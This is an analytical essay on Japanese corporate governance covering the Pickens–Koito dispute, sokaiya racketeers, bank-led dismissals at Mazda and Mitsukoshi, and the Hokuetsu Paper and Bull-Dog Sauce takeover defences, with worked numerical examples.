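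Pickens gave up in the spring of 1991. In *T. Boone Pickens* (1991), a newspaper article on his departure, he wrote that he would sell the stake "back to its former owner" without a profit. He always denied wanting greenmail, and nobody showed that he had demanded it. But he had bought the shares from a known greenmailer with that man's money and then sold them back to him, so it is hard to regard him as an independent investor.

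### Greenmail, prices or managers' jobs

The suspicion of greenmail was a sound reason to keep Pickens off the board, because a director sees confidential information that Watanabe could have used. It was a weaker reason to reject a higher dividend, which would have gone to every shareholder. Pickens also says he offered to nominate someone other than himself. A nominee chosen by Boone Co. would have been only a little more reassuring, but Koito could have proposed a neutral director if its sole concern had been Watanabe.

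Recio thinks that Koito would have treated any outside shareholder the same way, and that greenmail gave it a convenient excuse. As indirect evidence, he points out that companies with plenty of cash had begun to turn away directors nominated by their banks, even though the banks were long-term shareholders and nobody accused them of greenmail. This shows that a large or long-held stake was not enough to get a board seat, but it doesn't show how Koito would have treated an outsider who had bought shares with his own money.

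The relationship with Toyota gave Koito another reason to keep Pickens out. In *Pickens vs. Japan, Inc*, Pickens (1990) accused Toyota of running Koito through former Toyota employees and large orders. Elsewhere he described the low prices Toyota allegedly paid as a hidden dividend. Before tax, if Toyota paid Koito $20 million a year less than another customer would, it would lose $3.8 million through its 19% stake in Koito, for a net gain of $16.2 million. Boone Co., which owned 26.4% of Koito and bought no headlamps from it, would lose $5.3 million.

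Koito denied giving Toyota unreasonable discounts, and one of its executives said profit margins on sales to Toyota were not particularly low. According to Recio, most analysts reportedly believed Pickens. The accounts he sued for might have settled the matter. Recio adds that a low price could still have been good for Koito if it brought steady orders or help from the rest of the Toyota group. An outside shareholder cannot easily check this when the company will not show him the prices.

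The case is less useful as a test of whether the managers were protecting their jobs. Pickens asked for three or four of the 20 board seats, too few to dismiss anyone. Matsuura had, by Pickens's account, spent 28 years at Toyota, so he had more to fear from Toyota than from Boone Co. The friendly block protected Koito's managers from Pickens but gave them little protection from Toyota.

Matsushita, an old business partner of Koito, had a board seat even though its stake was about a fifth the size of Pickens's final stake. Pickens blamed his exclusion on hostility to foreigners, but American companies had not invited him onto their boards either. The supply relationship best explains why the friendly shareholders supported Koito, and the suspicion that Pickens wanted greenmail explains why the company fought him so hard.

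### What the senators heard

The Senate Finance Committee's *Japan's Keiretsu System* (1992) records the fifth time Pickens took his complaint to Congress, on 16 October 1991, after he had sold his shares. He told the senators that Japan's economy and stock market were "rigged" and that keiretsu broke the antitrust laws of both countries. He said he had never asked Koito for greenmail, only for a place on the board. He also said Toyota had four directors on that board, one more than he had claimed the year before. Neither his testimony nor his written statement mentions Watanabe or the source of the money.

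Lloyd Bentsen of Texas, who chaired the committee, asked whether the fall in Japanese share prices was making financial institutions more willing to sell their traditional holdings. Pickens did not think so. He expected small investors to lose confidence and cross-ownership to become even more pronounced, but cross-ownership had already peaked.

Senator Carl Levin of Michigan pointed out that corporations had owned 70% of the stock of listed Japanese companies in 1989, and he thought there could be no clearer proof of interlocking ownership. But that figure includes one-way holdings and shares held purely as investments. Levin also complained that car parts cost far more in Japan than in America. For example, a shock absorber that sold for $18 in the United States cost $83 in Japan. This seems to contradict Pickens, who said that Toyota bought parts too cheaply, but Levin's examples look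 like replacement-part prices, which a carmaker would not pay.

Edward Lincoln, an economist at the Brookings Institution, doubted that tighter ownership limits would achieve much. If Japan cut the banks' 5% limit to zero, he said, the banks would sell their shares to other members of their groups and the stable blocks of shares would survive. Friendly buyers had taken up shares in a similar situation after the recession of 1974, but they did not after 1990.

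Pickens wanted the American antitrust authorities to dismantle the keiretsu, but he admitted that he had spent only $50,000 to $100,000 on exploring an antitrust case, a small sum beside the cost of his stake. According to Recio, Pickens could also have tried a complaint in Japan. In trade talks that ended in June 1990, Japan had confirmed that its Fair Trade Commission could act against shareholders who used their votes to support a cartel or a boycott, and could even order them to sell their shares. Pickens could have nominated directors from companies that wanted to trade with Koito, then complained to the Commission when the block rejected them. But he would have had to show an unfair trade practice, and the lost vote alone would not have qualified.

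### Ordinary annual meetings

Most Japanese companies' shareholder meetings were much quieter than Koito's. *Shareholder activism in Japan* (Hilary and Oshika, 2003) found that more than 40% of the meetings in its sample lasted 25 to 35 minutes, close to the half hour that managers aimed for. In June 1996, meetings averaged 26 minutes and nobody asked a question at 86% of them, according to Luoma's blog post *Corporate Governance in Japan* (2011).

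Companies also met on the same day, usually at the same hour.

| Date | Companies meeting | Police on duty or alert |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June 1991 | 1,737 | 6,000 |
| 29 June 1995 | 2,104 | Over 10,000 |
| Late June 1996 | 1,766 of 1,884 (94%) | Not given |

The 1991 figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Can't Quiet Corporate Hecklers* (1991), the 1995 figures from IR Impact's *Different Stakes* (1995), and the 1996 figures from Luoma. Stockopedia's *Japan's shareholder meetings run on bunk clockwork* cites the stock exchange's count, in which the share of June meetings held on the same day peaked at 96% in 1995.

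The official purpose was to spread the sokaiya thinly. Besides threatening to disrupt meetings, sokaiya took money from managers to keep other shareholders quiet. *Making Sense of Japan's Sokaiya Racketeers* (West 1999) also describes an elite who charged companies for keeping other sokaiya away. Much of the business was blackmail over scandalous information, and companies often paid by subscribing to the sokaiya's magazines.

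A Japanese law that took effect in October 1982 made it a crime to pay shareholders for using or not using their rights. The number of sokaiya then fell from about 6,000 to about 1,000 by 1997, but payments continued. West cites a survey in which 77% of some 1,200 companies said they had paid sokaiya. Hilary and Oshika give 67% for what appears to be the same survey. Between 1983 and 1998, courts convicted executives of 36 companies that had paid a total of ¥474 million to 133 sokaiya, or about ¥13 million per company. None of the executives went to prison.

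Paying sokaiya could shorten shareholder meetings, as it did at the department store Matsuzakaya. Its meetings lasted four hours in 1994 and three hours in 1995. It began paying sokaiya in 1996, and that year's meeting took nineteen minutes.

The same law had made it harder for honest shareholders to speak, because it introduced the minimum stake for submitting proposals in order to keep sokaiya from doing so. The large sokaiya could afford the stake. In the 1990s one of them, Ryuichi Koike, used money from Dai-Ichi Kangyo Bank to buy exactly the number of shares he needed in each of Japan's four biggest securities firms. The firms then paid him nearly $6 million to keep their meetings quiet.

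Helpers could also silence critics without threats. At Tokyo Electric Power's 1991 meeting, a woman was asking about accidents at the company's nuclear plants when a man shouted that her questions were unimportant and that the meeting should go on. The chairman agreed and moved to the next item. The company denied any connection with sokaiya but conceded that one of its executives had attended a sokaiya's party that April.

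West gives two reasons why companies paid racketeers. Japanese companies disclosed little, so there was more to blackmail them with, and he finds that share prices fell after long meetings. Hilary and Oshika find no such fall. In their data, returns were higher in the year after an unusually long meeting than in the year before, and profitability improved. Companies that met on the common day had shorter meetings, fewer questions and lower profits. Weak companies may have chosen that day because they feared questions, so the comparison does not prove that the practice made them weak. But it suggests that managers wanted to avoid questions from other shareholders as well as from racketeers.

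### Votes and voice

The friendly block and the meeting practices separately frustrated outside shareholders. Pickens spoke at length in 1989 and faced hecklers in 1990, and he lost both times. A polite and thorough discussion would not have changed a result that rested on 61.1% of the shares. If the friendly companies had sold him their shares, heckling could not have saved Koito's managers, because a majority shareholder can elect directors.

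Short, simultaneous meetings mattered more at companies where friendly shareholders held a smaller block. An investor with shares in twenty companies could attend only one meeting, hear few answers and meet few other shareholders. Fewer outsiders then had a reason to vote, so friendly shareholders could win with well under half the shares. Sokaiya made this worse by giving managers a respectable excuse to avoid everyone's questions.

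Shareholder activists could also influence a company without winning a vote. In 2002 the Japanese investor Yoshiaki Murakami asked the clothing company Tokyo Style to pay higher dividends, buy back shares and appoint outside directors. Shareholders overwhelmingly rejected his proposals at an eight-hour meeting, but according to Hilary and Oshika, the company later did what he had asked.

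## Mazda and Mitsukoshi: when banks and group companies removed managers

By 1967 friendly shareholders held half of Toyo Kogyo, the Hiroshima company that made Mazda cars. In 1977 Sumitomo Bank, its main bank, forced out the president. No raider had appeared, and outside shareholders had no visible part in the decision.

Sumitomo Bank's power over Toyo Kogyo came from its loans. According to *The Sumitomo Bank, Limited*, an encyclopedia history, the bank had used its higher earnings to lend more to clients including Toyo Kogyo. The company's president, Kohei Matsuda, otherwise seemed hard to remove, because his grandfather and father had run the company before him and the Anti-Monopoly Law limited the bank to 10% of the shares.

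Mazda had staked its future on the rotary engine, which burned a lot of petrol. After oil prices jumped in late 1973, American buyers turned away from its cars, unsold stock piled up, and it lost about ¥17 billion in 1975. *The Mazda Turnaround* (Pascale and Rohlen, 1983) describes how Sumitomo Bank assured the other lenders that it would support the company and sent in its own people. One of them, Tsutomu Murai, became executive vice-president in January 1976. In December 1977 Matsuda moved from president to chairman, and Yoshiki Yamasaki, an engineer who had made his career at the company, replaced him.

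Matsuda's removal came four years after the oil shock and almost two after Murai's arrival. A lender could have acted much faster. A company that depends on short-term loans fails within months if its main bank stops renewing them, because the other lenders take that as a signal to stop lending too. Schaede writes that the bankruptcy laws were so cumbersome that large companies in trouble had little choice but to let their bank take over. But the bank also needed the company's engineers, dealers and suppliers to keep working, which was probably a reason to move Matsuda aside gradually.

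The Shashi's *The Sumitomo Bank–led Ford capital tie-up and rescue (1979)* presents the bank as directing the whole rescue. It says Mazda was too important to Hiroshima to be allowed to fail, and that the bank chose to expand when the situation called for cuts. Pascale and Rohlen give more of the credit to employees and suppliers. Mazda avoided mass layoffs and sent thousands of factory workers to sell cars at dealerships. The bank protected its loans, and most workers kept their jobs. Outside shareholders kept shares that a bankruptcy might have wiped out, while the Matsuda family lost control of the company.

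In 1979 the bank brought in Ford, which took about a quarter of the shares. Toyo Kogyo had turned down a foreign partner in 1967, the same year it placed its shares with friendly holders. Those holders did not block Ford, because the bank at their centre wanted it to invest. In 1996 Ford raised its stake to 33.4%, just over the third needed to veto a merger, and installed one of its own executives as president.

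### Control that depends on results

The economist Masahiko Aoki built a general theory from cases like this one. In *The Contingent Governance of Teams* (1994), he argues that managers and employees controlled a Japanese company while it was financially sound, and that control passed to the main bank when it was not.

Suppose that a company has wages and other running costs of 50 a year and owes its lenders 10 a year.

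| Yearly income | Who is in charge | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Above 60 | The managers | Lenders get their 10, and the managers decide what to do with the rest |
| 50 to 60 | The main bank | Lenders get whatever remains after running costs |
| 35 to 50 | The main bank | The bank puts in money to keep the company going |
| Below 35 | The main bank | The bank closes the company |

The last boundary assumes the bank will spend up to 15 to save this client. Toyo Kogyo belonged in the third row in 1975.

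Aoki explains this arrangement as a way to discourage slacking in teams. When a new car sells well, nobody can say how much of the success came from a particular engineer or manager. If 100 people share the profit equally, someone who slacks off loses only a hundredth of the profit that he costs the company. A full-time supervisor could watch for slacking, but he would be expensive and might keep the gains from everyone's hard work. Under Aoki's scheme, the insiders keep those gains in good years, and in bad years they all face intervention by the bank. That threat is serious for people whose skills are useful mainly at their present company.

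In this scheme, friendly shareholders keep bidders away from companies in the top row. Without them, a raider could take over a sound company and claim the surplus meant to reward the insiders.

It is hard for the bank to decide which clients to rescue and which to close, because its threat means little if it rescues them all, and good companies fail after one bad year if it rescues none. The bank also needs a reason to spend 15 on a client that may not recover. In Aoki's account, regulation provided that reason. The government controlled interest rates and limited competition, so a bank earned a comfortable profit from a long relationship and stood to lose it by abandoning a client. The Finance Ministry could also favour banks that behaved responsibly. Deregulation reduced those profits, and with them the reward for rescuing clients.

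The theory also assumes that the bank learns of a company's problems in time to act. In Aoki's account, the main bank judged a company's plans before lending, monitored it afterwards and decided what to do if it got into trouble. The other lenders relied on the main bank to do this. At Toyo Kogyo, the bank kept lending while the company committed to the rotary engine, and the bank took charge only after the cars stopped selling.

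### The vote at Mitsukoshi

Shigeru Okada, who became president of Mitsukoshi in 1972, lost his job even though the company had no loan crisis. Mitsukoshi was Japan's most prestigious department store chain and grew out of a draper's shop the Mitsui family opened in 1673. In January 1973 it became a full member of the Mitsui presidents' club, along with Toshiba and Oji Paper. Mitsui companies owned only a minority of its shares, according to Moore's *Mitsukoshi Ltd*.

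The Shashi's *Mitsukoshi* describes a company with few internal checks. Directors had no clearly fixed terms and no retirement age. In most Japanese companies, junior staff start a proposal and their superiors approve it in order of rank, with the most senior person signing last. At Mitsukoshi, forms circulated with the chairman's and president's seals already on them. Yoshiaki Sakakura, who fell out with Okada, had to leave the company.

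Problems at Mitsukoshi were visible to outsiders well before 1982. In 1979 the Fair Trade Commission acted against the company for forcing its suppliers to buy its goods. The same year Yamato Transport, which had delivered the store's parcels for more than half a century, ended its contract because of Okada's demands. Suppliers and partners could complain or stop doing business with Mitsukoshi, but they did not choose its president.

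In August 1982 Mitsukoshi held an exhibition of ancient Persian treasures, and newspapers reported that many of them were fakes. Stories also spread about the company's purchases from businesses run by Michi Takehisa, a jewellery designer close to Okada. Time's *Mitsukoshi ousts the boss* called Okada "unwilling to take responsibility for his actions". On 22 September the other sixteen directors voted unanimously to dismiss him as president. Police arrested him the following month over the purchases, and a court later convicted him.

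The directors could strip Okada of his executive powers by a majority vote of the board, without the support of a majority of the shares. With Okada excluded, they needed nine votes out of sixteen. He kept his seat on the board because only the shareholders could remove him from it.

Most of those sixteen men owed their careers to Okada. If only eight had stood up against him, he would have survived and probably got rid of them all. Each director therefore needed to believe that at least eight others would join him. Goro Koyama, a former president of Mitsui Bank who sat on Mitsukoshi's board, helped to reassure them. He and other Mitsui elders had decided that Okada must go, and once the directors knew this, they had less reason to fear that a rebellion would fail. They could also expect the friendly shareholders not to overturn the result at the next general meeting. Friendly shareholders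 deciding whether to sell to a raider also need to believe that enough others will join them.

Mitsui's standing gave it more influence over the store than its small stake did. Mitsukoshi had repeatedly recruited senior managers from Mitsui Bank and relied on the group for its sales to companies. The elders also had a reason to act unrelated to dividends, because newspapers were reporting that the oldest business to carry part of the Mitsui name had sold fakes.

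Aoki's theory does not explain this removal well, because Mitsukoshi was not failing to pay its lenders. Moore reports that profits fell in the early 1980s, but the company recorded a loss of ¥5.1 billion on unsaleable stock only in the year to February 1983, after Okada had gone. Berglof and Perotti's model, in which group companies use their votes to punish a president who stops cooperating, fits better, although the directors cast the votes that removed him.

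That model explains the delay less well. Okada was dismissed three years after the Fair Trade Commission's action but less than a month after the exhibition. Group presidents met every month and could have discussed him at any time. Gerlach found that these meetings were mostly social and that members only occasionally used them to discipline a company. The longest-serving presidents usually had the most influence, and managers told him that the Mitsui group had lacked the kind of strong leader who united Sumitomo. It was therefore hard to act against Okada, who had been president for ten years, until public embarrassment made it easy.

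### Testing the pattern on larger samples

The well-known dismissals at Mazda and Mitsukoshi might be exceptions. In the 1990s several economists checked whether presidents of Japanese companies generally lost their jobs after poor results, and whether banks were involved.

Kaplan (1994), in *Top Executive Rewards and Firm Performance*, compared the largest industrial companies in Japan and the United States. Executives' departures were about as closely linked to performance in Japan as in the United States, which suggests that friendly shareholders had not made Japanese managers untouchable. Losses raised a Japanese executive's risk of losing the job more than an American's, and weak share prices raised it less.

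In *Appointments of Outsiders to Japanese Boards* (1994), Kaplan and Minton counted cases in which a former banker, or a former executive of another company, joined the board of a large Japanese firm. Both kinds of appointment were more likely after a fall in the share price, and appointments of bankers were also more likely after a loss. In the year of either kind of appointment, the existing top executives were substantially more likely to leave.

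Kang and Shivdasani (1995), in *Firm Performance, Corporate Governance, and Top Executive Turnover in Japan*, separated forced departures from ordinary retirements. A retiring Japanese president usually becomes chairman, so they treated a departure as non-routine if the president did not stay on the board.

| Study | Sample | Event measured | What made it more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 119 Japanese and 146 American companies, 1980–1988 | Top executives leaving | Losses and poor share returns |
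| Kaplan and Minton | 119 Japanese companies, 1980–1988 | Bankers or other companies' executives joining the board | Poor share returns, and for bankers also losses |
| Kang and Shivdasani | 270 Japanese companies, 1985–1990 | Presidents leaving in a non-routine way | Low profits for the industry, poor share returns and operating losses |

In Kang and Shivdasani's data, a fall in earnings raised the risk of a non-routine departure more at companies with a main bank than at those without one. Companies with a main bank and large shareholders were also more likely to bring in the next president from outside. A bad year for the whole industry did not have the same effect as doing worse than competitors, which suggests that somebody was judging the managers' own performance rather than reacting to any bad result.

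These results count against the strongest version of Miwa and Ramseyer's argument that the main bank system did not exist. They are weaker evidence that bankers fired presidents. A company in trouble may invite a banker onto its board because it wants a loan, and its president may leave the same year because he is ashamed of the results. The trouble would then have caused both events, and neither would have caused the other. Kang and Shivdasani's comparison between companies with and without a main bank helps, but companies with a main bank also tended to borrow more, and a loss is more dangerous to a company with large debts.

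The definition of a non-routine departure also misses some removals. Matsuda became chairman when he lost the presidency in 1977, so the definition counts his departure as routine. If other banks also let the presidents they removed become chairmen, as Sumitomo did, the studies understate how often banks forced presidents out.

Share prices had some influence in all three studies, even though outside shareholders could not win a vote. A low share price may have embarrassed managers or their friendly shareholders. It is also an early sign that a company will have trouble repaying its debts, so even a banker who cared only about his loans would watch it.

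### What a lender wants from a manager

Lenders and shareholders can disagree about which managers should be removed. For example, a company that owes 80 might have to choose between a cautious plan that makes it worth 90 for certain and a bold plan that makes it worth either 150 or 50, with equal chances.

| | Cautious plan | Bold plan, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | 90 | 100 |
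| Lenders receive | 80 | 65 |
| Shareholders receive | 10 | 35 |

The bold plan is worth more overall, but lenders bear the losses if it fails and get nothing extra if it succeeds. They lose 15 on average, while shareholders gain 25. So a main bank would have reason to replace a president who chose the bold plan, even though the shareholders would have reason to keep him.

Japanese banks owned shares as well, which some observers thought would settle the conflict. Gerlach notes that the American economist Michael Jensen took Japan's banking groups as a model in 1989, when he proposed replacing scattered shareholders with institutions that held both the debt and the shares of a company. If a bank provides a fraction d of the loans and owns a fraction s of the shares, it gains from the bold plan when

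25s > 15d

or s > 0.6d. A bank that had made a fifth of the loans would need more than 12% of the shares. The law allowed it 10%, and only 5% from 1987. With 20% of both, it would gain 5 as a shareholder and lose 3 as a lender, so it would support the plan. Jensen's remedy works in this example, but the limits on bank shareholdings kept Japanese main banks too close to the position of an ordinary lender.

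Schaede writes that main banks cared more about a client's steady sales than about its profits, because their main concern was collecting interest on large loans. A president who kept the company growing at a thin margin suited such a bank, even if shareholders would have preferred a smaller, more profitable company.

In *Banks and Corporate Control in Japan* (1999), Morck and Nakamura examined whose interests banks served by studying when bankers joined the boards of listed Japanese companies in the 1980s. They found that banks acted mainly in the short-term interests of creditors at companies outside the bank-centred groups, but tended to prop up troubled companies inside them. They concluded that a bank's supervision need not lead managers to maximise the value of the company.

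This differs from Kaplan and Minton's more favourable reading of similar events, in which bankers and corporate shareholders played an important part in disciplining managers. Both readings can fit the facts, since a bank protecting its loans will often remove a bad manager, which also benefits outside shareholders. But a bank may remove an adventurous manager too soon even though the company is solvent, and it may support managers of group companies with poor prospects for too long. Its interests differ most from those of outside shareholders when a cautious manager pays every bill and wastes the rest of the money, because lenders then have no reason to complain.

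### Presidents who no longer needed the bank

That last kind of manager became more common in the 1980s, when deregulation made large companies less dependent on bank loans. Schaede reports that many of these companies eventually stopped borrowing from banks to invest, and that some were glad to be free of a bank that had restricted their choices.

In the earlier example, the main bank takes over when income falls below 60. If the company repays its loans, income can fall to 50 before it runs short. If it has also saved 30 in cash, it can then lose 10 a year for three years before it needs help. Repaying the debt therefore removes the bank's power over the president, while the friendly shareholders still protect the company from a bidder.

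A main bank still had its shares, but with 5% of the votes it could not remove a president alone. It needed a majority, and the other friendly shareholders had promised to support the managers. A lender can refuse to renew a loan without anyone else's agreement. This also helps to explain why cash-rich companies felt able to turn away directors nominated by their banks, as Recio observed around the time of the Koito dispute.

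Banks kept the power to remove managers at companies that still owed them money. On 25 January 1991, Sumitomo Bank removed Yoshihiko Kawamura as president of Itoman, a trading company that had survived on the bank's loans. The Los Angeles Times' *Leading Bank Caught Up in Newest Scandal* (1991) reports that police arrested him and five others that July in a case involving illegal share dealings and nearly $300 million in fraudulent art deals. But Kawamura was a former Sumitomo executive whom the bank had supplied and was supposed to supervise, and it removed him after the money was gone.

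Ichiro Isoda, who had helped direct the Mazda rescue, was the bank's chairman until he resigned in October 1990 amid growing scandals at the bank. Under Aoki's scheme, someone must also supervise the main bank. But a bank's shareholders were largely its own borrowers and insurance companies, so outsiders could not remove its president any more than they could a carmaker's. In their history, Morck and Nakamura single out main bank managers for their political connections and argue that such ties helped keiretsu managers keep powers they should have given up. The Finance Ministry could still put pressure on a bank, but the ministry's main concern was the stability of the banking system.

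The group's intervention in 1982 changed little at Mitsukoshi, as the company's next failure shows. Sakakura, the manager whom Okada had driven out, returned and became president in 1986. In 1988 the company began to develop golf courses. It spent ¥58 billion on land alone and made the loans for the project through a subsidiary. The Shashi reports that Akira Ichihara, then chairman of the board, later said he had known nothing about it.

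In October 1997 Mitsukoshi announced a special loss of ¥44.6 billion on the venture. Sakakura, who had moved from president to chairman in 1995, resigned from the board. The company and its subsidiaries had together lost money for seven years in a row, and a lender or group company might have questioned the management much earlier. After the loss became public, the labour union demanded a plan to renew the management, and the company set up a reform committee made up of directors.

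By then many banks were too weak to rescue companies. The Civil Rehabilitation Law of 2000 created a quicker court procedure for reorganising a company, which normally left the existing managers in charge. This gave a president who could not pay his lenders an alternative to liquidation or intervention by his bank. Schaede finds that Japanese institutional investors and foreign funds were meanwhile replacing banks as the main supervisors of large companies. These investors had no loans to protect and, unlike stable shareholders, were free to sell to a bidder.

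## Hokuetsu Paper and Bull-Dog Sauce: takeover defence in 2006 and 2007

Puchniak and Nakahigashi (2016), in *The Enigma of Hostile Takeovers in Japan*, report that stable shareholders owned 66.1% of the Tokyo market by value in 1985, 53.5% in 1997 and 32.9% in 2006. By 2006, a bidder for an average company could hope to buy a majority without persuading any stable shareholders to sell. Japan's largest paper maker bid for Hokuetsu Paper that year, and an American fund bid for Bull-Dog Sauce in 2007. Both bids failed.

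### Oji Paper's bid for Hokuetsu

On 3 July 2006, Oji Paper privately proposed a merger to Hokuetsu Paper Mills, the industry's sixth-largest company. Hokuetsu refused, and on 21 July it announced a third-party allotment of 50 million new shares to the trading company Mitsubishi Corporation at ¥607 each, according to The Japan Times' *Oji's play for Hokuetsu effectively over* (2006).

Two days later Oji announced an offer of ¥860 a share, about 35% above the last closing price, on condition that Hokuetsu cancelled the new shares. Hokuetsu went ahead with the share issue. Oji bid ¥800 when it opened its tender offer (a public offer to buy shares from all holders at a set price) on 2 August. Mitsubishi received its shares on 7 August.

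The Japan Times' *Paper maker kicks rival's merge offer* puts Mitsubishi's stake at 0.97% before the issue and 24.44% after it. If N is the number of voting shares in millions before the issue, then

0.0097N + 50 = 0.2444(N + 50)

and N is about 161. Oji owned 3.45%. The new shares made a majority much harder to buy:

| | Without the new shares | With the new shares |
|---|---|---|
| Voting shares | 161 million | 211 million |
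| Shares Oji had to buy for a majority | 75 million | 100 million |
| Cost at ¥800 each | ¥60 billion | ¥80 billion |
| Shares owned by neither Oji nor Mitsubishi | 154 million | 154 million |
| Proportion of those that Oji had to buy | 49% | 65% |

The Japan Times' *Oji gives up takeover bid* reports that Oji put its minimum outlay at ¥80.66 billion, close to the figure in the second column.

Mitsubishi could have sold its new shares to Oji within weeks for ¥9.65 billion more than it paid. Reuters (2006) cited a newspaper report that Mitsubishi would not sell even if Oji raised its price. At the 8% discount rate used earlier for the parts maker, refusing was worthwhile if Mitsubishi expected its alliance with Hokuetsu to bring in about ¥0.77 billion a year, which a large trading company could plausibly expect.

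Oji had been on close terms with Mitsubishi and assumed it would support the merger. According to The Japan Times' *Lessons from a paper chase* (2006), Mitsubishi reportedly agreed to buy the shares without knowing that Oji had already approached Hokuetsu.

Nippon Paper, the second-largest producer, then also bought shares in Hokuetsu. Its president said combining Oji and Hokuetsu "may disturb peace and order in Japan's paper industry" and that he did not want to merge with Hokuetsu himself. Euromoney's *Hostile bid subverts Japanese politeness* reports that he could not convince analysts that the purchase made sense, since new shares issued to Mitsubishi were about to shrink Nippon Paper's stake by roughly a quarter.

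The purchase made more sense as a defence. Oji wanted to own all of Hokuetsu, and holders of a third of the shares could block a merger. Mitsubishi's 24.4% was about nine percentage points short of that, and Nippon Paper's shares helped to close the gap. Nippon Paper also had an interest in preventing its largest competitor from growing.

The offer closed on 4 September. The Japan Times' *Oji Paper declares bid for Hokuetsu is a bust* (2006) reports that holders of only 5.3% of the shares had tendered, and Oji bought none. This figure probably understates how many shareholders liked the price. Oji had promised to buy only if it reached a majority, so anyone who expected the bid to fail had little reason to tender.

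Reuters reported in late August that about two thirds of the shareholders, including Mitsubishi, opposed the bid. Two thirds of 211 million shares is about 141 million. Without Mitsubishi's 50 million new shares, the opponents would still have held 91 million of the original 161 million, or 56%. If the estimate is right, a narrow majority opposed Oji even without the allotment. But the estimate came partly from a source at Hokuetsu, and the opponents may have included Nippon Paper, which bought its shares only after the fight began.

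Hokuetsu also campaigned for support among its employees, local officials and business leaders. The Institute for Public Relations' *Hokuetsu Paper Mills* credits this campaign with winning over the shareholders, but it is a case study of the communications firm that advised the company. The campaign may have encouraged undecided shareholders to wait, but it cannot explain Mitsubishi's 24.4% stake.

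### A share issue that nobody challenged in court

A board could issue shares at a fair price without a shareholder vote, but a shareholder could ask a court to stop an issue that was "extremely unfair". Judges looked at the issue's main purpose, allowing it if the company mainly wanted to raise money and blocking it if the board mainly wanted to keep control. Puchniak and Nakahigashi write that judges accepted almost any stated need for money, especially when the bidder looked like a greenmailer.

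A 2005 case showed that there were limits to how a company could defend itself against a takeover. The internet company Livedoor had bought 38% of Nippon Broadcasting System, a radio company with a valuable stake in Fuji Television. Nippon Broadcasting announced that it would give a friendly shareholder warrants, which are rights to buy new shares. If exercised, the warrants would have increased its share capital by 140% and cut Livedoor's stake to about 16%. No company of that size could plausibly need so much new money, and the Tokyo courts blocked the plan.

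The Tokyo High Court also listed four kinds of bidder against whom a board could defend itself without asking shareholders. They were greenmailers, those who would strip the company of important assets, those who would use its assets to secure or repay their own debts, and those who would sell off its property to pay a temporarily high dividend.

Livedoor won in court but failed to gain control of Nippon Broadcasting. The broadcaster's largest friendly shareholder bought more of its shares, and another friendly company borrowed much of Nippon Broadcasting's stake in Fuji Television, which had attracted Livedoor. In April 2005 Livedoor sold its shares to the largest friendly shareholder at a small profit.

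Puchniak and Nakahigashi think Hokuetsu's allotment appeared to be clearly illegal. The timing supports them, because Hokuetsu announced it less than three weeks after Oji's private approach. But Hokuetsu had a stronger justification than Nippon Broadcasting. Mitsubishi paid ¥30.35 billion in cash, which Hokuetsu said it needed to strengthen its plant in Niigata, and the new shares added 31% to Hokuetsu's capital, compared with 140% in Nippon Broadcasting's case. Judges had readily accepted such reasons before, so a court might well have allowed the allotment.

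No court ruled on Hokuetsu's defence because neither Oji nor the foreign investors who owned about 25% of Hokuetsu sued. Oji feared that a lawsuit would damage its relations with Mitsubishi. Not suing hurt Oji's chances, according to The Japan Times. Oji's business ties thus protected Hokuetsu in an unusual way, by restraining the bidder as well as the shareholders.

### Bull-Dog dilutes only the bidder

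Bull-Dog Sauce, a small company listed on the second section of the Tokyo Stock Exchange, made a popular brand of Worcestershire sauce. The American fund Steel Partners and its affiliates owned about 10.25% of it. On 18 May 2007 they offered ¥1,584 a share for the rest, and on 15 June they raised the price to ¥1,700. These facts come from the Supreme Court's decision in the case, published on the Courts of Japan website.

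Bull-Dog asked Steel what it planned to do. Steel replied that it had never managed a company in Japan, did not intend to manage this one and had no business plan for it. It saw no need to answer questions about making and selling sauce, and it gave no details of how it would recover its investment. On 7 June Bull-Dog's board opposed the bid and put a defence on the agenda for the annual meeting on 24 June.

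Under the plan, every shareholder received three rights for each share. Each right could turn into one new share, except that Steel could not use its own. Bull-Dog would instead pay Steel ¥396 for each of its rights, a quarter of the first bid price. A bidder with a fraction x of the shares would end up with

x / (x + 4(1 − x))

For the 10.52% that Steel held by then, this gives 2.86%, the figure in Yanaga's *Use of Share Options as an Anti-Takeover Defense Measure in Japan*. Yanaga puts the payment to Steel at about ¥2.3 billion.

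Steel lost most of its votes but, by its own valuation, no money. For each original share, it received 3 × 396 = ¥1,188 and kept the share itself. Because there were now almost four times as many shares, that share was worth about a quarter of ¥1,584, or ¥396, which brought the total back to ¥1,584.

The other shareholders broke even only if Bull-Dog was worth ¥1,584 a share. Yanaga reports that the bid was 20% above the market price on 14 May, which implies a market price of ¥1,320. If that was the true value, the payment transferred about ¥385 million from the other shareholders to Steel, or ¥23 for each of their original shares. They also gave up the chance to sell at ¥1,700, which was ¥380 above the 14 May price.

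Hansen, in *Japan's First Poison Pill Case, Bulldog Sauce v. Steel Partners*, describes the payment as greenmail in effect. The company paid a hostile shareholder an above-market price to protect itself, but the resemblance is incomplete because Steel kept its shares, whereas the Yowa raiders sold theirs. The formula also let the bidder set the price. A fund could receive more by bidding higher, at a greater risk that shareholders would accept its offer.

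The method also becomes more expensive as the bidder's stake grows. Bull-Dog's 19 million shares were worth ¥30 billion at the first bid price, and the company paid Steel three quarters of what Steel's shares were worth at that price. If Steel had owned 30%, the same formula would have cost about ¥6.8 billion.

After losing in court, Steel continued its bid at ¥425 a share. This was a quarter of its earlier ¥1,700 offer, so Steel was offering the same total for what had been one share, although Just Food describes the change as slashing the offer. The bid failed, and Steel sold its stake in April 2008.

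### Who voted for the defence

The plan needed two thirds of the votes cast and received 88.7% of them, which was 83.4% of all the votes in the company. Takahashi and Sakamoto, in *Japanese Corporate Law*, treat these percentages as the results of two separate motions, but the court's text gives both for each motion.

Dividing 83.4% by 88.7% gives a turnout of 94%, so holders of about 10.6% of all votes attended without supporting the plan. Steel alone had more than 10%, so almost nobody else who voted can have opposed it.

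To pass at that turnout, the plan needed 62.7% of all votes. The next table shows how many votes must have come from other holders if Bull-Dog's friendly block had a given size and voted solidly for the plan:

| Assumed friendly block | Owned by everyone else except Steel | Proportion of those shares that supported the plan | Proportion Steel needed to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, the market average | 57% | 89% | 37% |
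| 50% | 40% | 84% | 53% |
| 63%, enough to pass it alone | 27% | 76% | Out of reach |

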